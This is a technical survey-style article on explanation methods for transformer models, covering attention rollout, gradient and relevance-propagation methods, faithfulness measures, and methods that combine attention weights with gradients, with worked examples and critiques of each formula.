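# Combining explanation methods for transformer models

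## What transformer explanations show and how they are tested

A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into small pieces and repeatedly exchanges information between them. Its inventors designed it for text in 2017, and it now underlies language models as well as many systems that classify images or sound. Anyone running a transformer can see its input and output, but the calculation in between uses millions or billions of learned numbers with no individual meaning that a person could look up. An explanation method tries to account for one particular output by computing attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input, or each internal component, contributed to it. If a model classifies a film review as negative, a high score for the word "dull" and a score near zero for "the" would mean that "dull" contributed heavily to the classification.

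Dozens of explanation methods exist, they often give different scores for the same output, and each has known faults. Several research groups have therefore proposed combining them, hoping that the strengths of one method will cover the weaknesses of another. The test of any such proposal is whether the combination reflects the model more accurately than the best single method in the set. Beating the average method is much easier, but it isn't enough, because a user who knows which method is best can use that one alone.

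### How a transformer turns input into output

The model first splits its input into tokens. In text, these are words or fragments of words. An image model uses square patches of the picture as tokens, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide yields 196 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original design), and adds information about the token's position.

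The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention block, in which several attention heads work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward block that transforms each vector separately. An attention head builds a new vector for each token as a weighted mixture of the vectors of all tokens:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,V$$

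Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ (queries, keys and values) are three learned linear transformations of the token vectors, $d$ is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is the weight on token $j$'s value vector in the output for token $i$.

Residual connections and layer normalisation (LayerNorm) are also important for explanation. A residual connection adds each block's input to its output, so a token's earlier vector is carried forward along with what the block computed. LayerNorm recentres the numbers in a token's vector and rescales them to a standard size.

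Many classifiers also add a classification token to the start of the input. This token has no content of its own but collects information from the other tokens through the model's layers, and the final classifier uses only its vector. Explanation methods that depend on this token fail on models without one, and it is often absent. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested five modern families of image transformer, none of which has a classification token.

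### Four kinds of signal

*The Explainability of Transformers* (Fantozzi and Naldi, 2024) surveys 95 papers and sorts explanation methods by the part of the computation each one uses: attention weights, gradients, activations (the values inside the network during an ordinary run), or perturbations of the input.

Attention weights are the obvious place to look, because the model computes them anyway and they already resemble token scores. A single layer's weights are hard to interpret, though, since in later layers each vector is already a mixture of many tokens. Attention rollout follows the mixing through the whole stack. It averages the heads of layer $l$ into one matrix $A_l$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual connection, and multiplies layer by layer:

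$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

If the classification token in the first layer draws 20% from itself, 50% from "dull" and 30% from "film", the formula changes these shares to 60%, 25% and 15%. After the last layer, the classification token's row of $R$ is the explanation.

The rollout formula does not depend on the class, so an image model that gives some probability to "dog" and some to "cat" has the same rollout map for both. The formula also leaves out the value vectors, the feed-forward blocks and the final classifier, so a token can have a large weight and still contribute almost nothing. As Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) note in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, rollout assumes that tokens combine linearly, according to the attention weights alone.

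A gradient does depend on the class. It measures how fast the score $f$ for a chosen class changes when one input value $x_i$ changes slightly. The method known as input times gradient multiplies the two:

$$R_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, $f = \sum_i w_i x_i$, multiplying each input by its gradient gives exactly that input's contribution, $w_i x_i$. But a transformer is highly nonlinear, and the gradient is only its slope at a single point. A word can be decisive even where that slope is near zero. For example, when a model gives its answer a probability of 99.9%, a small change to the word that determined the answer barely changes that probability.

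Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, traced the problem to specific components. They started from conservation, the requirement that the scores sum to the model's output, and checked whether input times gradient preserves the sum at each step backwards through the network. Attention heads break it, and LayerNorm breaks it badly. If $y$ is the output of LayerNorm and $x$ its input, then

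$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, the bracket is about 0.00001, so the scores on the input side sum to almost nothing. The reason is simple enough. LayerNorm undoes any overall change in size, so making its whole input 10% larger leaves its output practically the same, and the sum of input times gradient measures precisely the effect of such a change.

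Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, repairs some of this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the real input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores now sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, but the user has to choose a baseline and the software has to compute the gradient at many points. Fantozzi and Naldi report a range of 20 to 300. Gradient methods may also degrade in large transformers, according to earlier work cited in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025).

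Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) imposes conservation from the start. It begins with the output score and hands it back one layer at a time, each neuron dividing its share among the neurons that fed it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$. If a neuron has 10 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its total input, they receive 7.5 and 2.5 units.

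This rule suits networks made of weighted sums. An attention head, however, multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input, so the method's designers must choose how to divide the relevance between them. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the vectors being mixed and none to the tokens whose queries set the weights. AttnLRP, a later variant, assigns half to each factor. Both choices satisfy conservation but can produce different maps of the same prediction, so conservation alone cannot show which is right.

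New architectures need new rules, too. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) applied existing rules to five image models that shrink their grid of patches from stage to stage. Deep in the network, the relevance either fell to exactly zero or grew several times larger, yet the heatmaps still looked sensible and passed tests of whether they pointed at the object. The paper's rankings need some caution because it promotes a replacement for these rules, but the failure itself can be checked by adding up the relevance scores and comparing the total with the model's output.

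Grad-CAM, a method for image models, uses activations and gradients together. It takes the grid of activations $A^k$ for each channel $k$ near the end of the network, averages the gradient of the class score over the grid to get one weight $\alpha_k$ per channel, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

$$M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

For a transformer, the software must first arrange the patch vectors back into a grid. The method assumes that each grid position still corresponds to a place in the image, but attention can weaken that correspondence.

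Perturbation methods need no access to the model's interior. They alter the input, run the model again and record how the output moves. Occlusion masks one region at a time. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The score of feature $i$ is the average change in output from adding $i$ to a group $S$ of other features, over all possible groups:

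$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $M$ features, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. An exact calculation needs $2^M$ runs of the model, more than a million for a sentence of 20 tokens, so practical versions sample some of the groups of features.

Besides the computation it takes, masking has a second problem. A sentence with half its words masked is unlike most of what the model saw in training, so the model's response may have little to do with how it handled the original. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Towards Transparent AI* that it is unclear which baseline should replace a missing feature. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) point to earlier findings that models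 stay confident after most of the input tokens are removed, even when the remaining text looks like nonsense to a person.

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues gives rough measurements of these differences for 13 methods applied to 1,000 images. The results below are for the standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, but most of the running times are averages over eight models. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the heatmap when the input changes very slightly, so a lower value means a steadier heatmap. The pointing game score is how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object, which a random point does 61% of the time.

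| Method | Signal | Time per explanation | Max-sensitivity | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | attention | 41 ms | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Input times gradient | gradient | 22 ms | 3.29 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | gradient | 480 ms | 1.11 | 0.64 |
| AttnLRP | relevance propagation | 57 ms | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Grad-CAM | activation and gradient | 27 ms | 1.94 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | perturbation | 11,011 ms | 1.00 | 0.76 |

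Rollout is by far the steadiest method, but it barely beats a random point at finding the object. Steadiness alone is weak evidence of quality, since a map that never changed would score a perfect zero. Grad-CAM finds the object most often on this model, but on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a different form of attention, it drops to 0.55 and does worse than chance. The methods fail in different places, which is the basic reason to expect gains from combining them. This evidence is only suggestive, because neither column measures whether the map is faithful to the model.

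The families overlap more than a table suggests. Fantozzi and Naldi class Grad-CAM as a gradient method and integrated gradients as a mixture of gradient and perturbation, whereas the image benchmark treats integrated gradients as purely a gradient method. So some methods treated as single are already combinations.

Explicit combinations were also common by early 2024, when the survey closed. It counted 38 papers that used attention alone, 10 that used attention with gradients, 5 that used attention with activations and 2 that used attention with perturbation. Among papers that introduced a new method, the largest group, seven papers, used attention with gradients, while four used attention alone. Most of these combinations are fused methods, which are single explanation methods that use two or more signals in one formula. A typical example is Grad-SAM, which multiplies attention weights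 by their gradients. The tally shows what researchers built and used, which is weak evidence about what works.

### Disagreement between methods

The practical push to combine explanation methods came from people who ran several and got conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often met disagreement between methods. It bothered them when the top features or their order differed between explanations, or when a feature counted for the prediction in one explanation and against it in another. They cared little about differences in the raw numbers, which they knew were on different scales.

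Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to hold the same position in both lists. On a news classifier with $k = 11$, it was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, two perturbation methods that score whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or indicated that the practitioner did not know what to do. None of the models in this study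 was a transformer.

Neely and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small transformer language model, on five text classification datasets and compared the token rankings from six explanation methods on 500 examples per dataset. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Attention rollout had a tau of only 0.05 to 0.27 with the other five methods. A tau of 0.2 means that two methods put 60% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP reached 0.39 to 0.55, but Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, so the two methods are far from independent. Overall, agreement was substantially lower on DistilBERT than on an older recurrent network.

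How to interpret disagreement between explanation methods depends on why they differ. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) take the optimistic view. Each method derives importance in its own way and has its own strengths and weaknesses, so it makes sense to ask how best to combine them. They merge the finished outputs of several methods into a single explanation, called an ensemble of explanations, much like averaging several noisy measurements of one quantity.

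The analogy holds only if the methods measure the same quantity, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that they often don't. A plain gradient is a slope, while a SHAP value is an average over masked versions of the input. Two correct calculations can also differ because they use different baselines, or because one explains a probability and the other a raw score. On this view, disagreement is informative only after those choices match, and it would be surprising if a gradient map and KernelSHAP agreed. Averaging the two might not give a good estimate of either quantity.

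A third possibility is that a method has its own biases, regardless of the input. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods on two classifiers from the BERT family of language models and found systematic preferences for certain words and positions. Merging could cancel such biases if they differ from method to method, but a bias that most of the methods share survives merging and looks like a consensus.

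All three causes probably operate at once, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Researchers therefore cannot tell from disagreement alone which method is wrong, or conclude from agreement that any method is right. Neely and colleagues make the same point about agreement and argue that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

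Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person would point to. A faithful explanation is implausible whenever a model is right for the wrong reason. For example, if a medical classifier detects a disease from an artefact left by the scanner, a faithful heatmap highlights the artefact and will look absurd to a radiologist. A heatmap that highlights the lesion instead looks convincing, but it hides the defect that the radiologist most needs to know about.

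Researchers test plausibility and faithfulness differently. For plausibility, they compare the scores with human annotations, such as the words that readers marked as decisive in a review. Atanasova and colleagues do this with average precision, which is high when the marked words sit near the top of the method's ranking. They note that agreement with people does not necessarily mean the scores explain the model's prediction. The pointing game also tests plausibility, because its target is the object in the photograph and the model may have relied on the background. Neely and colleagues advise having people check whether explanations match their intuition for the task, which is another test of plausibility. That may be good advice for a product, but it cannot establish faithfulness.

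Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody knows the true attributions for a large trained model. Instead, researchers usually change the input and observe how the output changes.

### Measures of faithfulness

A removal test masks the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest, or keeps only those parts, and measures how the output changes. For text there are two standard versions, which Atanasova and colleagues trace to work by DeYoung and colleagues in 2020. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on input $x$, let $x_{k}$ be the input reduced to its $k$ highest-scoring tokens, and let $x_{\setminus k}$ be the input without them. Then

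$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_{k})$$

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.30 without the top fifth of the tokens and to 0.85 with only that fifth. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, which confuses many readers of results tables.

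Both comprehensiveness and sufficiency are needed because text is redundant. If a review contains both "dull" and "tedious", deleting "dull" may barely change the prediction, even though "dull" alone is enough to produce it. An explanation that ranks "dull" first would then have poor comprehensiveness and excellent sufficiency at $k = 1$. Since any one value of $k$ is arbitrary, researchers usually average over several. Atanasova and colleagues mask from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10% and compute the area under the curve of the classifier's performance on the whole dataset, rather than its probability for one input.

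Image researchers draw the same kind of curve under other names, and *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) calls insertion and deletion curves the standard benchmarks for attribution quality. The deletion curve starts from the full image and removes pixels from the highest score down. The insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order. With $n$ steps, the areas under the curves are

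$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(x_{\setminus k}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(x_{k})$$

A good explanation makes the probability fall sharply early in deletion and rise early in insertion, so lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Averaged over all $k$ from 0 to $n$, the text measure comprehensiveness equals $f(x)$ minus the deletion score, and the text measure sufficiency equals $f(x)$ minus the insertion score, provided that the tester fills the gaps in the same way. In practice, papers use different fillings (a mask token, black, grey, a blur) and remove different fractions of the input, so their scores are rarely comparable.

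All four of these measures use only the order of the scores. Two others use their sizes, and they perturb parts of the input at random instead of starting from the top. Decker and colleagues give both definitions. Infidelity treats the attribution $\phi$ as a forecast of how far the output will fall:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

$I$ is a random perturbation, the amount the tester subtracts from each input value. The product $I^{\top}\phi(x)$ is the predicted drop in the output, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual drop. If the predicted drop is 0.40 and the actual drop is 0.25, the squared error for that perturbation is 0.0225. Infidelity is the average of these errors, so lower is better. For a linear model with weights $w$, setting $\phi = w$ makes every prediction exact and the infidelity zero. Input times gradient already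 includes the input value, so scores of that kind need a version of infidelity in which $I$ only marks the features the tester removed.

Faithfulness correlation compares the same two quantities but asks only whether they rise and fall together:

$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \mathrm{corr}_I\big(I^{\top}\phi(x),\ f(x) - f(x-I)\big)$$

The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. In the image benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, however, every method scored close to zero, which is one of several reasons to doubt removal tests. Doubling every score in an attribution leaves the correlation unchanged but can make the infidelity much worse. This matters for ensembles because their methods produce scores on different scales, and whoever merges them has to rescale them first. A merged explanation can therefore score better than its members on one measure and worse on the other.

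## Methods that multiply attention by gradients

The most common way to combine two signals is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. An attention weight shows where information could flow, but *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that it does not show whether the final class depends on that flow. The gradient measures this dependence.

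### The first-order argument

The case for multiplying, rather than adding or averaging, starts from one attention matrix $A$ in one head. Hold everything else fixed and treat the class score $f$ (the raw score, before the model converts it to a probability) as a function of $A$ alone. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, write its first-order approximation as

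$$f(A) \approx \sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\, G_{ij}, \qquad G_{ij} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

Each product $A_{ij}G_{ij}$ then estimates how much token $j$ contributes to the score through token $i$. Strictly, the sum of these products approximates $f(A) - f(0)$, which is how much the score would drop if every weight in the head were zero, and the formula leaves out $f(0)$. The calculation is input times gradient with attention weights in place of input values, so it shares that method's weakness of using the slope at a single point.

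The gradient also brings back something that rollout ignores. A head's output for token $i$ is $O_i = \sum_j A_{ij}V_j$, so the chain rule gives

$$A_{ij}\,G_{ij} = (A_{ij}V_j)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial O_i}$$

The bracketed term is exactly what token $j$ adds to token $i$'s vector, so it accounts for token $j$'s value vector $V_j$. A token with a large attention weight and a negligible value vector now correctly gets a score near zero.

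Suppose a model classifies a review as negative, and the classification token attends to three words:

| Token | Attention weight | Gradient | Product | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| "dull" | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "charming" | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |

Attention alone ranks "film" first, while the product ranks "dull" first. Most methods then set negative values to zero, which removes the evidence against the class from "charming". The final scores therefore don't distinguish "charming" from a word that had no effect on the model's output. Clipping also raises the total from 0.31 to 0.36, so the scores no longer add up to the approximation that justified them.

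The gradients are computed as if the three weights were independent, but softmax forces the weights to sum to one, so the model can only move attention from one token to another. Moving 0.1 of weight from "film" to "dull" would raise the score by about $0.1 \times (1.0 - 0.1) = 0.09$, so only the differences between gradients matter for any change the model could make. If all three gradients were 1.0, no redistribution of attention would change the score to first order, yet the products would equal the attention weights. Each product estimates the effect of deleting a token's contribution without replacing it, which never happens in the running model.

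### Grad-SAM and the negative gradients

A transformer has many attention matrices, so every method needs a rule for joining them. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, chose the simplest one and averaged. Their method explains classifiers built on BERT. For $L$ layers, $M$ heads and $N$ tokens, the score of token $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{LMN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A^{lm}_{ji}\,\max\!\big(0,\,G^{lm}_{ji}\big)$$

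The inner sum runs over the tokens $j$ that attend to token $i$. A token scores highly when other tokens attend to it strongly and more attention to it would raise the class score. The sum covers all tokens, not just the classification token, so the formula also works for models without one.

Barkan and colleagues set negative gradients to zero because many small negative products can cancel a large positive one. The standard BERT model has 144 heads, so in a 50-token sentence each token's score is a sum of 7,200 entries. The researchers found that many entries combine an attention weight close to zero with a negative gradient. For example, a thousand entries with weight 0.001 and gradient −0.5 add up to −0.5, which cancels one entry with weight 0.5 and gradient 1.0. In their removal tests, the clipped product did better than the unclipped one on all four datasets.

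This reason is empirical, and it conflicts with the first-order argument, in which negative terms count as much as positive ones. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) examines why nearly all methods clip negative gradients, and compares three options for image models: positive gradients only, complete gradients with their signs, and absolute values. With absolute values, the map is no longer specific to the class, because evidence for and against it looks the same. Complete gradients do well on images with two kinds of object. In an image of two animals, for example, they give the target animal positive scores and the other animal negative ones, whereas clipped maps often leave some positive score on the other animal.

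Complete gradients fail on pictures with a single object, and the negative scores can even shift the map towards the background. Cui and colleagues attribute this to all 1,000 classes depending on the same region, so that evidence for one class and against the other 999 falls on the same patches. They address this by adding a second class to the picture. Their heatmap comparison mostly tests plausibility, meaning whether a map looks right to a person, but it still suggests that the right treatment of negative scores depends on the purpose. Clipping them is reasonable for ranking the tokens that support a class, but a poor choice for finding out what nearly changed the prediction.

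### Following information from layer to layer

Averaging over layers gives a token credit for the attention it receives, but it doesn't trace where the information goes next. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined gradients with the layer-by-layer multiplication of rollout. They also replaced the attention weights with relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, since a head's queries and keys are only part of what it computes. Later papers call the method Transformer Attribution. For each layer it forms

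$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\max\!\big(0,\; G^{(l)} \odot R_A^{(l)}\big)\right]$$

where $R_A^{(l)}$ holds the relevance of each attention weight, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. The explanation is the classification token's row in the product of the matrices $I + \bar{A}^{(l)}$ over all layers.

Computing the relevance scores is the hard part. When a residual connection adds 1,000 and −999 to give 1, the usual rule splits one unit of relevance into 1,000 and −999, which add up to the correct total but are useless individually. Chefer and colleagues rescale each branch according to the absolute size of its total, which here gives each branch about 0.5. They apply the same rescaling where a head multiplies attention weights by values, because the usual rule assigns the full relevance to both factors and so counts it twice.

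Unlike an attention weight, relevance can be negative. Because clipping happens after the multiplication, an entry with negative relevance and a negative gradient has a positive product and counts as support for the class.

Relevance propagation needs custom code for every type of layer. In 2021 Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped it and went back to the attention weights themselves:

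$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\max\!\big(0,\; G^{(l)} \odot A^{(l)}\big)\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{(l)} R$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix because each token contains only itself before any attention. The update runs from the first layer to the last, and the classification token's row is again the explanation. This method, which later papers call TransMM or GAE, needs only one forward and one backward pass.

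Suppose the entry for "dull" attending to "painfully" is 0.2 in $\bar{A}^{(1)}$, and the entry for the classification token attending to "dull" is 0.3 in $\bar{A}^{(2)}$. If all other entries are zero, the update gives "dull" a score of 0.3 and "painfully" a score of $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, although the classification token never attended to "painfully" directly.

The first-order argument doesn't support this last multiplication, because the gradient of a layer-1 weight already takes in everything that happens afterwards. Cui and colleagues count this as an advantage over rollout, since the gradient covers the later nonlinear steps and the final classifier. If layer 2 made no use of "dull", the layer-1 gradient for "painfully" would already reflect that, so multiplying by the layer-2 entry counts layer 2 twice. The argument supports a separate estimate for each layer, which is closer to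 what Grad-SAM averages.

In practice the difference may be small. Expanding the update for two layers gives

$$(I+\bar{A}^{(2)})(I+\bar{A}^{(1)}) = I + \bar{A}^{(1)} + \bar{A}^{(2)} + \bar{A}^{(2)}\bar{A}^{(1)}$$

Chefer and colleagues note that multiplying by gradients typically leaves small values in these matrices. When entries are around 0.01, the chained term is about a hundred times smaller than the others, so the result is close to the sum of the layers' matrices. Words that affect the prediction through other words, like "painfully", therefore get little credit.

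The small values matter more in models with two inputs, such as an image and a question about it, where cross-attention passes information from one input to the other. For these models, Chefer and colleagues rescale each row of the accumulated matrix, without its identity part, to sum to one, so that a token's context counts as much as the token itself. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, regard this step as unjustified and replace it with $R^{qk} \leftarrow R^{qk} + \bar{A}R^{kk}$, where $q$ is the input that attends and $k$ is the input it attends to. When they put a version of the rescaling back, it improved the match with object outlines at one threshold and worsened it at a lower one, so their test doesn't settle whether the rescaling is justified.

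### Weighting heads and choosing layers

Both of Chefer's methods average the heads after multiplying. *GMAR* (2025), short for Gradient-Driven Multi-Head Attention Rollout, uses the gradient more coarsely, to give each head a single weight:

$$w_h = \frac{\sum_{i,j}|G_{h,ij}|}{\sum_{h'}\sum_{i,j}|G_{h',ij}|}, \qquad R \leftarrow R\,\Big(\sum_h w_h A_h^{(l)}\Big) + \alpha I$$

A variant uses the square root of the summed squares instead of the absolute values. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the residual connection.

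Both variants discard the sign of the gradient, so a head that works entirely against the predicted class gets as much weight as one that works equally strongly for it. The class affects the explanation only through the weights given to the heads, which cannot change the ranking of tokens within a head. The three-word example has only one head, so its weight is 1 whatever the gradients are, and "film" still ranks first.

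The algorithm in *GMAR* has two further oddities as printed. It computes one set of head weights and applies it in every layer, although the third head of layer 1 has no particular connection to the third head of layer 12. It also adds the identity after multiplying by the attention map, instead of adding it to the map before multiplying. Two layers then give $\tilde{A}^{(1)}\tilde{A}^{(2)} + \alpha\tilde{A}^{(2)} + \alpha I$, where $\tilde{A}$ is the weighted map. This omits the route through layer 1's attention and then layer 2's residual connection. *GMAR* also inherits the assumptions of rollout, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes as empirically motivated but not theoretically justified.

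FocusViT, a method for image models from Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, keeps the entry-by-entry product and adds head weights like those in *GMAR*, but computes them separately for each layer. It then adds the layers instead of multiplying them, starting from a layer $m$:

$$S = \sum_{l=m}^{L}\sum_{h} w_h^{(l)}\,\max\!\big(0,\; A_h^{(l)} \odot G_h^{(l)}\big)$$

The gradient enters twice, so a head whose gradients are twice as large contributes about four times as much. The stated reason for adding is that long products of attention maps shrink towards zero. This is true of products of attention maps alone, but the identity matrix in the TransMM update already preserves each layer's own term, as the expansion above shows.

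FocusViT skips the early layers because their maps tend to be noisy. To choose the starting layer $m$, it tries different layers on validation images and keeps the one with the best faithfulness score, such as insertion or deletion. This is sensible, but it tunes the explanation to a removal test, so later comparisons on similar tests favour FocusViT if the competing methods are not tuned in the same way. The paper presents its two central claims, about gradient weighting and layer skipping, as observations that provide intuition, and does not prove them.

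The formula may also have a sign error. The paper uses the gradient of the training loss, which for classifiers usually falls as the correct class becomes more probable. Keeping the positive part would then retain the attention that counts against the class. Elsewhere the paper refers to sensitivity to the class scores, which is presumably what was meant, but the sign is worth checking before implementing the method.

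| Method | What the gradient multiplies | Treatment of negative values | How layers combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-SAM | Attention weights | Set to zero | Average |
| Transformer Attribution | Relevance of attention weights | Set to zero after multiplying | Rollout product |
| TransMM | Attention weights | Set to zero | Rollout product |
| GMAR | Whole heads | Sign discarded | Rollout product |
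| FocusViT | Attention weights and whole heads | Set to zero for weights, sign discarded for heads | Sum from a chosen layer |

### Shapley values over gradient-weighted attention

Each of these methods produces a matrix of token-to-token scores that it must reduce to one score per token. Eggen and colleagues do this with Shapley values. They first average the clipped products over all layers and heads, as Grad-SAM does, to get a matrix $M$. They then define a game in which the players are tokens and the value $v(S)$ of a group $S$ is computed from entries of $M$ instead of by running the model on masked text. This takes much less computation, because $M$ needs only one forward and one backward pass.

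The simplest game adds up the classification token's entries, $v(S) = \sum_{i\in S} M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$. Adding token $i$ to any group raises the value by the same amount:

$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S) = M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$$

The weights in the Shapley formula sum to one, so $\phi_i = M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$. In the three-word example, the Shapley values are 0.06, 0.30 and 0, the same as the input scores. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that this game only returns the original values, up to a scaling factor. The method was still their strongest attention-based method on most of the tests. Its improvement over Grad-SAM therefore comes from using only the classification token's row of $M$, not from the game theory.

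Another of their games values a group by the attention its members pay each other, $M_{ij} + M_{ji}$ for every pair, with $M_{ii}$ as the value of a token on its own. Their closed formula for this game simplifies to

$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}(M_{ij}+M_{ji}) + \tfrac{1}{N}\Big(M_{ii} - \tfrac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}M_{jj}\Big)$$

where $N$ now counts only the ordinary tokens. Each pair splits its value equally, and the last term is a small correction for single tokens. The result is half the sum of what token $i$ gives and receives, which again needs no game.

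The remaining game replaces $M_{ij}+M_{ji}$ with the larger of the two. The same derivation works with $\max(M_{ij}, M_{ji})$ in place of the sum, because the larger of two fixed numbers is also fixed. Eggen and colleagues, however, write that the maximum rules out a similar simplification, and for long texts they estimate the values from 100 sampled groups, which only added noise.

Shapley values have attractive guarantees, including that the scores sum to the value of the full group. Here those guarantees apply to the game built from $M$. Eggen and colleagues note that they carry over to the model only as far as $M$ describes it.

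### Adding sparse autoencoder features

The other extension uses information from outside the attention heads. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites one of the model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026), a thesis that also covers endoscopy images and everyday photographs, uses these features to correct TransMM. For the medical images, the autoencoders expand vectors of 768 numbers into 49,152 possible features, with 128 active at a time.

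The method applies the multiplication principle to features. For patch $t$, let $x_t$ be its vector in some layer, $g_t$ the gradient of the class score with respect to that vector, $f_t$ the feature activations and $D$ the dictionary, so that $x_t \approx D f_t$. The patch's score sums activation times gradient over all features $k$:

$$s_t = \sum_k (D^{\top}g_t)_k\,(f_t)_k$$

The method then measures how far each score lies from the median patch, in units of typical spread, and turns that distance $\hat{s}_t$ into a gate:

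$$w_t = c^{\tanh(\kappa \hat{s}_t)}$$

With $c = 10$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a median patch has a gate of 1, and a patch one unit above the median has a gate of about 2.9. All gates stay between 0.1 and 10. They multiply the columns of TransMM's map in a few chosen layers, before the usual update.

Šula reports better faithfulness scores than plain TransMM on all three datasets. What the features contribute is less clear, because the sum over features can be rearranged:

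$$s_t = g_t^{\top} D f_t \approx g_t \cdot x_t$$

The score is input times gradient for the patch's vector, apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error and a constant offset, because adding up all the thousands of features reverses the step that split the vector into them.

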